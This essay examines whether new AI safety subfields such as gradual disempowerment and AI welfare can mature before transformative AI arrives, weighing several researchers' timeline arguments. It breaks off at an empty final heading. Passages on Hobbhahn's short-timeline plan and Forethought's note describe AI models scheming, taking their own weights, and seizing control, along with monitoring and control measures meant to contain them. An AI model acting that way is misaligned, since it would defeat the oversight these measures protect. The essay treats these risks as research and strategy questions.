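# Short AI timelines and the time new AI safety subfields need to mature

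## What it means for a safety subfield to mature in time

AI safety is research on preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Most of it has dealt with people deliberately misusing AI or an AI system with the wrong goals abruptly seizing control. Between about 2024 and 2026, researchers started several subfields on other problems, including AI welfare, gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups. A subfield here means a group of researchers who share a problem, some basic concepts and a sense of what counts as progress. New subfields normally take years to mature, but some forecasters now expect AI to transform the world within a few years. Anyone who founds, funds or joins a young subfield therefore has to ask whether it can produce results in time for them to be used.

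*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) described how humanity could lose control without any AI system staging a takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human labour and thought. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, people lose some of their influence in both ways. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want than one that taxes their wages. The systems also affect one another. Firms that have replaced their workers can spend their new wealth on influencing policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody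 has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

The subfield's first big paper came out in January 2025. About a year later, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project then moved its medians for that milestone about a year and a half earlier in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Even with a 2030 deadline, the subfield has roughly five years from that first paper, and nearly two of them have passed.

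### Transformative AI, timelines and windows

The deadline for a subfield to mature is the arrival of transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this as AI that brings on a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his concrete markers is AI that can do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016 for about what it costs to hire people. Transformative AI need not think like a human or match humans at everything, so a system that only sped up science could qualify.

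*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) pointed out that the comparison with past revolutions is hard to make precise, and later writers have defined transformative AI in other ways. In his essay *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord set the threshold at civilisational change, such as AI doubling the global rate of technological progress or making half of all people permanently unemployable. A commenter objected that one milestone could be reached without the others, and that people would argue for years about whether the world had passed any of them. Ord agreed that the milestones were vague but kept them because he wanted to know the date by which work on AI must have had its effect. A more precise test, such as AI that can replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs, leaves forecasters puzzling over the last one per cent, which has no bearing on that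 date. Judging whether a subfield can mature in time depends on the same date, so transformative AI here means AI that changes civilisation as a whole, for instance by doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. People tend to quote only the median, which hides how wide the distribution can be. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, but his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The window is the time between now and the arrival. Nobody knows how long it is (Ord, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), thinks a decade is likely), so we can only estimate the odds that a subfield matures in time. A five-year project would finish within the window for some possible arrival dates but not for others.

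### Usable and self-sustaining

A subfield is usable when it has produced at least one framework, method or finding that a laboratory, a government or other researchers act on. It is self-sustaining when it can attract money and people without relying on a few founders or funders. People call both stages "mature" without distinguishing them, but a subfield can reach them many years apart.

The idea of a self-sustaining field comes from Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, who studied the histories of ten academic fields that each aimed to build a technology. They looked for steady funding from diverse sources, many research groups seeking that funding, and a clear identity, with shared goals and agreement on the main problems. Clean meat, or meat grown from cells, shows that a field can have a plan and public attention for years before it becomes self-sustaining. By about 2005 it had a roadmap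 to large-scale manufacturing, plenty of press and some scientific interest. They judge that it could still have faded into obscurity in 2010, after the Dutch government had cut its support, though they call the case borderline. They count the field as self-sustaining from 2013, when it had some 30 laboratories, its first startups and a televised hamburger tasting.

Quantum computing developed faster. In 1993 it was a modest theoretical field supported by general physics funding. Peter Shor then published an algorithm showing that a quantum computer could break widely used codes, and by 1996 parts of the US government were organising workshops and calling for research proposals. Safety subfields differ from both examples because they have no product to show the public, but the same order of events applies. A handful of people can make a subfield usable with one paper, provided someone else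 takes up the work. To become self-sustaining, the subfield also needs several funders, research groups that would survive the founders' departure, and students who finish their training. These depend on one another, since funders prefer to see a result first and students prefer fields that already have funders.

Gradual disempowerment has arguably reached the nearer milestone, at least by a lenient standard, because other researchers have used its framework. Seven months after the founding paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) based one of its risk pathways on a gradual-disempowerment scenario, in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live. A year later, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiqued such gradual accounts, treating them as a new class of risk scenario and examining the one by Kulveit and colleagues.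 Criticism shows that researchers are engaging with the framework, but it is a weaker sign of maturity than use. Neither paper is evidence that money and people would keep coming if the six original authors moved on.

Which threshold of maturity matters for a subfield depends on when transformative AI arrives. Whether the subfield could have raised funds in 2035 makes little difference if transformative AI arrives in 2030. But if it arrives in 2045, a group that published something useful in 2026 and dissolved in 2029 may have left nobody to keep the work current.

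Progress towards either line can be seen in frameworks, trained people, and results that someone acts on. A framework sets out the problem and its open questions for newcomers. Kulveit and colleagues supplied one made up of six linked claims, which begin with social systems' present dependence on people and end with people losing control of them. Trained people can carry the work forward without a founder's close guidance. Results that someone acts on include a test that a laboratory runs before releasing a model, or a measurement that a ministry relies on. In the founding paper, Kulveit and colleagues call for one such result, a way to estimate how far disempowerment has gone, but they do not provide a working measure. A good framework can come from a single paper, while trained people and usable results usually take longer and depend on more people than the founders.

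### When work on a future risk is worth most

People who worry about existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, have long asked whether to start such work now or later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord asked how the value of an hour of labour depends on when it is done. He found one reason to work later and four to work sooner.

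The reason to wait is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI was not the most critical risk, that she picked the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. In any of these cases, she could have done more by working later with better information.

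Course setting, by contrast, favours acting early. It is work that decides the direction of later work while that direction is still easy to change. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one particular risk when it should be training people with more general skills. The sooner someone notices and corrects this, the less labour is wasted. Ord counted his own paper as course setting.

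Self-improvement is also better done early, because there are more years left to use the skills. This is why people take their degrees at the beginning of their careers. Organisations can improve themselves too, by running more efficiently or by making their own collapse less likely. Ord counts only improvements that last and take little upkeep.

Growth means spending labour now to have more labour later. Money saved or invested at a few per cent a year might buy twice as much work in two or three decades. Recruiting people to a cause can yield far more, since recruits recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well yield a hundred hours later. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its core values or fall apart.

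Another consideration is serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another, however many people are working. Builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. Deep research may be similar, in which case some of it has to begin well before anyone needs the answer. Ord was least certain about this consideration. The examples he had found in the business literature suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

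Putting these together, he recommended a decade weighted towards course setting, self-improvement and growth, with most of the direct research on specific risks left for later. He thought specific research done too early might have less than a tenth of its later value, while early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He allowed exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, or that wins academic respectability and so draws in many more researchers. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a founding paper, fits that exception fairly well.

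### The same considerations in a short window

Ord concluded from a survey of 174 experts that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years off. The experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. With only a few years to go, the five considerations do not all shrink in proportion.

Short timelines reduce the value of movement growth most. A movement that grows by 20 per cent a year, which is in the range Ord had in mind, becomes about 95 times as large over 25 years, close to his hundredfold return. Over four years it only doubles. Short timelines also reduce the value of self-improvement when the training is long. A doctorate begun in 2026 may end after the deadline, though a three-month course is still worthwhile.

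Short timelines also reduce nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing what future work will need to address. This strengthens the case for direct work now, because the systems that matter are closer to the ones researchers can already study and there is little time left to wait. Some subfields benefit more than others. People who test AI models can study existing ones, while people who study gradual disempowerment are still trying to foresee an economy in which human labour has lost most of its value, and they could be badly wrong about how it would work.

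Course setting becomes more urgent in a shorter window, even though less work is at stake in total. If a field puts in the same effort every year, a year in the wrong direction wastes about three per cent of the work in a thirty-year window and a quarter of it in a four-year one. Serial depth starts to limit what can be finished at all. A two-year lead time hardly mattered to Ord's plans, but it takes up half of a four-year window. Work that needs a short chain of steps has to start at once. If the chain is longer than the window, adding people will not get the work finished, and it is worth starting only if the early steps are useful on their own.

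Ord later added a further reason for early direct work, in a note that credits his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. If the danger comes soon, few people will have worked on it by then, so each extra hour counts for more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. Let S be the safety problem if roughly human-level AI comes within 20 years, and L the problem if it comes 20 to 70 years out. The relative value of an extra unit of work is then

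v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will prove to be, and r is all the effort the problem will receive before anyone needs the answer. The r term is upside down because he assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort, which makes a marginal unit worth less the more others contribute. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave him guesses, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied out, these make work on the early scenario about three times as valuable. In a second model he supposed that work breeds more work exponentially. The n and r terms then drop out, and in their place comes the ratio of the work already done on the two problems, L over S, with a median guess of 3. That gives 0.66, so work on the later scenario wins by about half.

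His "soon" ends in 2035, so anyone with a median of 2030 must think S more likely than L, which raises the first ratio from 0.22 to above 1. If that ratio is exactly 1 and the other guesses stay the same, both models favour early-scenario work, by factors of 15 and 3. Those other guesses are eleven years old, and the ones for r ranged from 1.4 to 30, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. It is also hard to say which model fits the founding of a subfield, because founders do direct research on a problem while recruiting others to work on it, and the two produce results at different times.

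## The case for work that pays off within a few years

One response to short timelines is to favour projects that can affect AI laboratories or governments within a few years, and to be slow to start fields that depend on training a generation of students.

The view gained ground in January 2025, just after new models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek led many people to shorten their timelines. In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, Alex Lintz (2025) argued that these advances, Donald Trump's return to the presidency and huge spending on data centres had made many AI governance strategies obsolete. He still wanted the field to be ready for longer timelines, but he thought people should now be able to explain how their work would matter within a few years, and should heavily discount plans that needed several years of work first.

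### Early arrival finds the world least prepared

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, it will come before the laws and safety methods that another decade might have produced, so catastrophe is more likely if AI comes early. Oscar Delaney concludes in *What timelines to act on* that anyone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall should expect much of the risk to come from unusually early arrivals. Suppose early arrival has a 30 per cent chance and carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, while late arrival has a 70 per cent chance and carries a 3 per cent risk. Early arrival then accounts for about three quarters of the total risk.

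But work does not necessarily do the most good where the danger is greatest. Delaney mentions a model in which the chance of a good outcome, p, rises with effort along an S-shaped logistic curve. A little extra effort then raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. In the example, p is 0.80 if AI arrives early and 0.97 if it arrives late, so extra effort achieves about five times as much in the early case. For a pessimist who puts these chances at 0.05 and 0.40, it achieves about five times as much in the late case. The argument from unpreparedness therefore suits people who think the risk is moderate. People who expect disaster by default may do better to work on the later scenarios, where they still have a reasonable chance of success.

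### Few people plan for it

Cotton-Barratt's formula gives extra weight to early arrival because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. Michael Dickens, who reviewed parts of the AI safety field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, thinks the large majority of current safety efforts work best if transformative AI is at least two decades away, though he puts the chance of its arriving within five years at 25 to 75 per cent. He thinks short-term work would be neglected even if that chance were only 10 per cent. He wants less long-term academic research and more people talking to policymakers and drafting bills.

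Delaney offers little evidence for this imbalance. He cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, but research can also be quick, so the ratio is weak evidence of which arrival dates people are planning for. He suggests that someone should analyse how the community divides its effort between timelines. Trevor Levin also argues for giving short timelines extra weight in *Timelines to what?* (2026), a post for the funder Coefficient Giving, but he is not sure that the field's current allocation is far from right.

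Delaney and Lintz add that near scenarios are easier to plan for because we have a fair idea of which companies will build the systems and how. If AI comes much later, the methods and the balance of power may be different. Knowing the main companies still doesn't settle what to do, however. Lintz expected researchers outside the labs to lose access to the best models, and recommended taking jobs inside. A commenter replied that the previous year's evidence suggested the opposite, because openly available models had moved closer to the frontier and outside researchers were mostly better placed.

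### Changing plans later

Someone who prepares for transformative AI to arrive early can still make a new plan if it has not arrived by 2030, but someone two years into a ten-year programme when it arrives has no time to do so. Delaney calls this advantage option value, and it favours starting with short-term work and moving to longer-term work if the evidence points to a longer window. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made a related point in reply to Ord's *Broad timelines*. He expects work aimed at short timelines to carry over well to longer ones, but less so the other way round.

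Delaney admits an exception for some long-term plans, such as community building, which involve too many steps that must happen in sequence to be rushed at the end. Much of the work of founding a field falls under this exception. At 20 per cent growth a year, a community that starts four years late will always be about half as large as it would have been, unless it grows faster. Option value is a good reason for an engineer to choose the quicker of two projects, but a much weaker reason for a funder to delay paying for the first doctoral students in AI welfare.

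The delay would do less harm if short-term projects built the research community anyway. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor agree that direct work on short-timeline problems creates a community that could later work on other problems. They also warn that some long-term work loses value if people put it off. How much of the community's expertise carries over probably depends on the subject. A team that builds software to monitor AI models trains engineers who could move to another technical problem, but it trains few of the philosophers and political scientists needed to study AI welfare and gradual disempowerment.

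Switching plans also requires evidence clear enough to act on, and recent evidence has not been that clear. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) recalls that opinion reversed just as he finished researching why people's timelines were getting longer. Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he said that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In April 2026, Greenblatt (2026), in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to a little under 30.

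Anyone who switched to long-term plans in the autumn of 2025 would have had reason to switch back by the following spring. Waiting until advanced AI looks unlikely to arrive soon would avoid such reversals, but it could postpone community building indefinitely. For example, a forecaster may see a 30 per cent chance of arrival within four years in 2026, and still see the same chance of arrival within four years in 2028.

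### Whether a 30 per cent chance is enough

Lintz argued that even a 30 per cent chance of AI arriving within four years could justify making that scenario the top priority, because it would happen soonest and preparing for it often has little downside if AI arrives later.

How much this second reason matters can be worked out with a simple comparison. Let a long-term project be worth 1 if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early. Let a short-term project be worth L if AI arrives early and s if it arrives late, where s is the part that carries over. With a 30 per cent chance of early arrival, the short-term project is better when

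0.3L + 0.7s > 0.7, or L > 2.33 × (1 − s)

If none of the short-term project's value carries over to longer timelines, it must do more than 2.3 times as much good in its own scenario as the long-term project does in the other. If it does half as much good as the long-term project under longer timelines, 1.2 times is enough. Lintz's claim therefore requires only a modest advantage, provided the work stays useful. At the 10 per cent chance of short timelines that Dickens mentions, the thresholds rise to 9 and 4.5 times.

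The comparison undervalues some young subfields because it gives the long-term project no value if AI arrives early. For example, other researchers already use the framework from the founding paper on gradual disempowerment, and this would still be true if AI arrived in 2028.

### What a short-window plan contains

Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals while appearing to cooperate. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), he imagined a company that expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. He wanted to have the best possible plan ready for such a company.

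He set two minimum goals for the company. The first is to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, so that neither thieves nor the model itself can take them. The second is to make sure that the first AI to substantially speed up safety research is not scheming successfully. That AI could then help make its successors safe.

The measures he considered essential mostly extend tools that existed in 2025. He wanted developers to keep models reasoning in text people can read, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses, and to monitor both that reasoning and the models' actions. He also wanted them to develop "control" methods, meant to limit the damage a scheming model can do, and asked for better tests, stronger security and more research into how scheming arises. A second tier included safety culture, more openness about companies' plans, and fundamental research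 such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He wanted fundamental research to continue, but thought that solving the fundamentals first was too risky with two or three years left.

Neither tier contains work on AI welfare or gradual disempowerment. Hobbhahn dealt with the problem behind AI-enabled coups only by assuming that laboratory leaders would be trustworthy enough to use their first powerful system for safety research. He also assumed sufficiently good international governance. Because he limited the plan to work that people could finish in two or three years, he had to take for granted some of the things that newer subfields study, though he called the post low-effort and presented the plan as a bare minimum.

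Hobbhahn also assumed there would be no major new laws or treaties. A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* found this plausible but pointed out that it excluded work that might make the US government act, such as showing senior officials what dangerous models can do or preparing proposals in case political concern suddenly rises. Another commenter objected to the claim that leaving out any essential measure would very likely lead to catastrophe. Hobbhahn conceded the point and said he meant that the risk would be higher than humanity should accept.

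Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has since taken up both monitoring and government work. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026*, it was building a monitoring team and had a product that monitors coding agents in real time. The monitoring part of his plan became a working tool in about sixteen months. Apollo also planned an office to work on policy and US national security, and Hobbhahn has testified before the US Senate about scheming. Other quick gains have proved fragile. Hobbhahn had praised the companies' voluntary safety policies as a great step in the right direction, but the post *Have we already lost?* reports that Anthropic, which pioneered them, has substantially loosened its own.

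### The argument against the new subfields

Dickens applies similar reasoning to AI welfare, gradual disempowerment and several other problems, which he considers extremely important and more neglected than the risk of AI with the wrong goals. He says a policy field would ideally spend 10 to 20 years writing reports and building consensus before advocates pressed governments to act, but he thinks transformative AI will probably arrive sooner. He argues that there is little benefit in working on these problems now if transformative AI can help solve them, and little hope of solving them in time if it cannot because some early choice becomes permanent. He would rather slow AI development down, which would give all these subfields more time.

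The dilemma leaves out problems that people could solve in the time available, but only if they start now. Dickens acknowledges this possibility and thinks it unlikely, though he says he gave it little thought. He also sets a high standard by asking whether a subfield can solve its problem, since a subfield can become usable long before that.

He accepts this lower standard for another young area, the effect of AI on animals. He recommends trying to change how companies train their models, and reports that one leading company already uses an animal welfare benchmark. He also thinks three to six months of well-aimed research could find more projects that work on short timelines. He saw no such projects in the AI welfare research agendas he read, but he did not search further and was quite uncertain about leaving the subject aside. He wants a new subfield to have a practical next step that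 someone can take soon, which is possible even when the subfield is very young.

### How the case stood in 2026

Later versions of the case are more moderate. Delaney, writing after Ord's essay of March 2026, weighed the arguments above against reasons to act on longer timelines, such as that many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence later, and that a future US administration may be more willing to regulate. He found the case for shorter timelines "a bit stronger" and suggested focusing on the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which one sees a 30 per cent chance of arrival. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 puts that date between 2027 and 2030. But Delaney thought that people at leading AI companies should concentrate on very short timelines, and secondary-school students on longer ones.

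Levin compared taking a two-year master's degree from January 2027 with going straight into a policy job. He assumed that the degree would make each later year's work 40 per cent more effective until 2036. For the most important decisions about AI, he used a spread of dates that Greenblatt had endorsed, with 15 per cent of their importance falling before 2029, 45 per cent between 2029 and 2036, and 40 per cent later. The student would miss the first 15 per cent but gain 40 per cent of the next 45, which is 18, so the degree came out ahead. But Levin thought work before 2029 would have more leverage, and when he counted it three times as heavily, the policy job was the better choice.

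Levin warned that his multipliers might be completely wrong, but any multiplier above 1.2 would reverse the result because the two options were already so close. He thought research aimed at longer timelines fared worse than the degree, because it would reach a more crowded field and would depend on guesses about conditions that might be quite different from today's. Research in a new subfield faces the same difficulty, but the people the subfield trains can move to other problems if those guesses are wrong.

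## The case for founding fields despite short forecasts

In his March 2026 essay *Broad timelines*, Ord argued that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and that people working on AI risk probably do too little of the work that takes five years or more to produce results. His examples include founding and nurturing a new research field, building a movement, doing foundational research and training students in AI safety.

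### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord thinks everyone should spread their probability over many possible dates. Well-informed people have argued about AI timelines for years and still disagree. Anyone confident of a narrow range has to believe that the experts outside it are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, but when two experts disagree, the other one sees it more clearly about half the time. Most forecasters are also unsure of their own answers. Ord cites a set of leading estimates, collected by the research group Epoch AI in 2023, in which every 80 per cent interval was at least 50 years wide. His own 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038.

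Toby Ord concludes that the community should hold a portfolio of projects, some that will be useful soon and others that will be useful only if AI comes late, though each person can still specialise. According to the summary of his interview in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, people who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should not give it up just because AI might come first.

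The slower work in the portfolio has to be useful in a world that may look very different. In *Broad timelines*, Ord writes that by 2035 the leading companies may have changed, China may have overtaken the West in chips, and unemployment may have made voters hostile to AI. He is therefore less keen on approaches that depend on the details of today's world. For a new subfield, this favours general concepts and adaptable people over something like a detailed proposal for the companies that lead in 2026.

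Slow work can also prepare for political openings that do not exist yet. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord gave the example of the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is looking for a fundamentally different way to build AI, with stronger guarantees of safety. Ord imagines that governments might one day be willing to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and they may be more willing if Bengio's team can show them a credible safe route to the same benefits. Wiblin added that he knew of no organisation devoted to what people should do once there is no work left for them, and that building one would take many years. Gradual disempowerment raises a similar problem.

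Ord is less sure that the community has the balance wrong. He suspects people working on AI risk have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and are betting on it, but he admits nobody can easily see the full range of their work. A commenter on *Broad timelines* disagreed, saying that almost no research reports on problems other than alignment (giving AI the right goals) cover how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord complained about people who say everyone should do only work that has an impact within a year. Wiblin said he had never heard anyone go that far. Ord thinks governments make the bigger mistake, by giving far too little attention to early arrival.

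### A book that takes five years

Ord once assumed he had no time to write another book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, including planning, writing, publisher's delays and a year or more for people to read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within those five years at about one in five, so the survival probability (the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the time the book pays off) is about 80 per cent. If the book would be worthless when it comes too late, it keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have had without a deadline.

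The same reasoning shows how much better a slow project has to be than a quick one. Let the quick project be worth 1 and be almost certain to finish in time. Let the slow project be worth M if it finishes in time and nothing otherwise, with a survival probability of S. The slow project is the better choice when

M × S > 1, or M > 1/S

A slow project with an 80 per cent chance of finishing before AI arrives needs to be only 1.25 times as good as a quick one to match its expected value. If the project takes until 2038, Ord's median date for AI's arrival, it needs to be twice as good. Ord told 80,000 Hours that slow projects are quite often ten times as good as anything a person could do quickly. He also thinks people give too much weight to how they would feel if AI arrived while their manuscript was at the printer's.

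Ord's examples of large multipliers are Giving What We Can and the field of AI governance. He and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord had to ask what that meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice.

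Both ventures succeeded, and Ord does not say how many similar ones failed. Someone deciding whether to found a field in 2026 cannot know whether it will succeed. If a successful field is worth ten times as much as the quick project but only one attempt in five succeeds, founding a field is worth twice as much on average. A survival probability of 80 per cent reduces that to 1.6 times, so founding the field is still the better choice. At 50 per cent, the two are equal. The odds of success here are only illustrative, but with odds like these the usual risk of failure can matter more than the risk of AI arriving first.

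In *Broad timelines*, Ord guesses that if someone's best option, ignoring AI timelines, would take 5 to 10 years to pay off, it would still be their best option about half the time after allowing for timelines. He gives no calculation, and the claim is more modest than his multipliers might suggest. If the risk of being too late were the only consideration, few plans should change, because he thinks the best option is often several times better than the second best. But he also counts the present neglect of AI safety and governance, which sometimes raises the value of direct work today by more than that risk lowers the value of a slow project. The guess applies only to people whose best option is slow to begin with, so it does not mean that half of all effort should go into such projects.

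### A field that needs 15 years

A wide distribution of AI arrival dates helps a slow project only if the project would finish after the median date. Someone certain of 2030 would give a 15-year field no chance, whereas someone with a median of 2030 and a long tail of later dates would give it some chance. A five-year book, however, would almost surely come out in time if Ord were nearly certain that AI would arrive in 2038. It faces a one-in-five risk only because he spreads his probability widely enough to include the next five years.

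The chance that a new field matures in time depends almost entirely on the tail of the forecast. A field that begins in 2026 and takes 15 years is ready in 2041. Ord, whose median is 2038, puts the chance that AI has not arrived by 2041 at a little under one half, so the field would have to be just over twice as good as a quick alternative. Kokotajlo, as Ord described his view to 80,000 Hours, gave a 90 per cent chance of arrival within 14 years. That leaves less than a 10 per cent chance that the field is ready in time, so it would have to be more than ten times as good. The two are not forecasting quite the same event, but both would agree that their distributions are wide, so width alone does not justify a 15-year project.

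Forecasters also give the tail of a forecast the least thought. Wiblin worried in the same interview that the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, had modelled fast progress in much more detail than slow progress, and that its late dates might reflect little more than an acknowledgement that progress could take longer. Ord suggests that forecasts might give late dates too little probability because many forecasters ask when companies could build such systems, while planning depends on when they will. A treaty or moratorium could delay AI for years after it became technically possible. Ord thinks this alone makes it credible that there is at least a 10 per cent chance of no transformative AI by 2040. A field that needs 15 years to mature would benefit from such a delay even if the forecasters were right about the technology.

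A field can be useful in less than 15 years, though. Ord's book has little effect before it is published, but a field can produce a framework in its first year, as research on gradual disempowerment did, and train people before it can support itself. On Ord's figures, a field that delivered half its value after five years and half after twelve would keep 65 per cent of that value on average, compared with 50 per cent if all of it came after twelve. On Kokotajlo's figures, a field that delivered half after four years and half after fourteen would keep about 30 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if all of it came after fourteen. Founders can therefore improve their odds by producing something usable early, even if the field takes much longer to support itself.

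### Leverage at different dates

Greenblatt pointed out in the most popular reply to *Broad timelines* that survival probability is only part of the calculation. He thinks most people should still focus on early arrival because their work can make more difference in that case, for much the same reasons that Delaney gives. Ord conceded in the 80,000 Hours interview that he had probably focused too much on the chance of being too late, but he answered that Greenblatt's reasons apply to some people more than others. They may apply to a safety theorist who could drift into unproductive theory if given many years, but much less to someone who wants to reach a senior government post by 2035.

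Greenblatt was referring to leverage, the difference a given effort makes if transformative AI arrives at a given date, regardless of how likely that date is. MacAskill and Taylor tried to compare leverage across dates in a January 2026 research note for Forethought. They call the note rough and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. They consider scenarios in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

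They separate two ways of improving the long-term future. One is to make it less likely that AI systems seize control from people. The other is to make the future better if no such takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. If p is the chance of avoiding takeover and v is the value of the future when people do avoid it, the expected value is p × v. The gains from the two kinds of work are then

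- reducing takeover risk: (increase in p) × v
- improving the future: p × (increase in v)

The value of each kind of work thus depends on progress on the other problem. Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator then controls everything, and preventing a dictatorship achieves nothing if AI takes over anyway.

According to Forethought's note, people have the most leverage to reduce takeover risk if advanced AI arrives within 2 to 10 years. Researchers and policymakers who can start immediately have the most leverage if it arrives near the beginning of that range, when few people are able to do the work. Funders have more leverage if it arrives towards the end, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well without time to train new researchers. A slower transition might also let funders pay for large numbers of AI workers that are about as capable as people and under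 human control.

For improving the future, MacAskill and Taylor favour arrival after 10 years or more, because they expect p to be higher then. Society would have longer to prepare, and they think AI would probably improve more slowly once it began to automate its own development. They cannot tell whether v would be easier or harder to increase. More time would bring more money, more researchers and better ideas, but the AI safety community has close ties to today's leading companies and would probably lose much of that influence if governments or Chinese companies took the lead.

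Because the second factor is unknown, the comparison depends on how much p changes. Suppose p, the chance of avoiding takeover, is 80 per cent if AI arrives early and 97 per cent if it arrives late. The same improvement in v then counts for only 1.2 times as much in the late case, and a modest loss of influence over AI companies would cancel the advantage. For a pessimist who puts the chances at 5 and 40 per cent, it counts for eight times as much. MacAskill and Taylor's recommendation to work on late scenarios, which they call tentative, is therefore much stronger for people who expect disaster by default.

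### Where the 30 to 50 per cent comes from

MacAskill and Taylor also estimate that the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more if AI research is automated by 2035 than by 2027. The figure applies only to work on takeover risk. Someone who could reduce that risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced people who can start immediately would achieve this larger reduction.

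The appendix to the Forethought note assumes that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and it lists four conditions for reaching one. The first is that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling almost everything, and the second is that no war, pandemic or similar catastrophe derails civilisation. The third is that enough power goes to people whose values would turn out well after careful reflection. The fourth is that those people don't fix their values too soon, fall for corrupting ideas or fail to strike good bargains with others. Each author guessed the probability of meeting each condition, given that the earlier ones held and AI had not taken over, and multiplied the four probabilities.

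| Chance of meeting each condition | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Power goes to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
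| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's estimate for 2035 is 29 per cent higher than her estimate for 2027, and MacAskill's is 54 per cent higher, which gives the rounded range. Their 2027 estimates differ by a factor of four to five, mostly because MacAskill thinks far fewer people have good enough values. Their ratios of 2035 to 2027 are closer, but this is weak confirmation because they worked on the estimates together and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of his arguments.

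Most of the 30 to 50 per cent comes from values and reflection, the two conditions that are hardest to estimate. Between the 2027 and 2035 scenarios, MacAskill's chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power rises by only 8 per cent in relative terms, while his figures for values and reflection each rise by more than 20 per cent. Taylor's numbers follow the same pattern. She calls her figures for values and reflection "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. The published arithmetic also seems to contain a slip, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting it would reduce her estimate of 2035's advantage over 2045 from 93 per cent to about 75 per cent.

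The figures therefore rest on little more than judgement, as the Forethought note acknowledges. It says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have given early arrival the highest rating. Its main point is that the benefit of preventing a takeover depends on how good the future would be afterwards. That principle holds whatever the numbers are, but a founder cannot work out from it which date to plan for.

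### Where the young subfields fall

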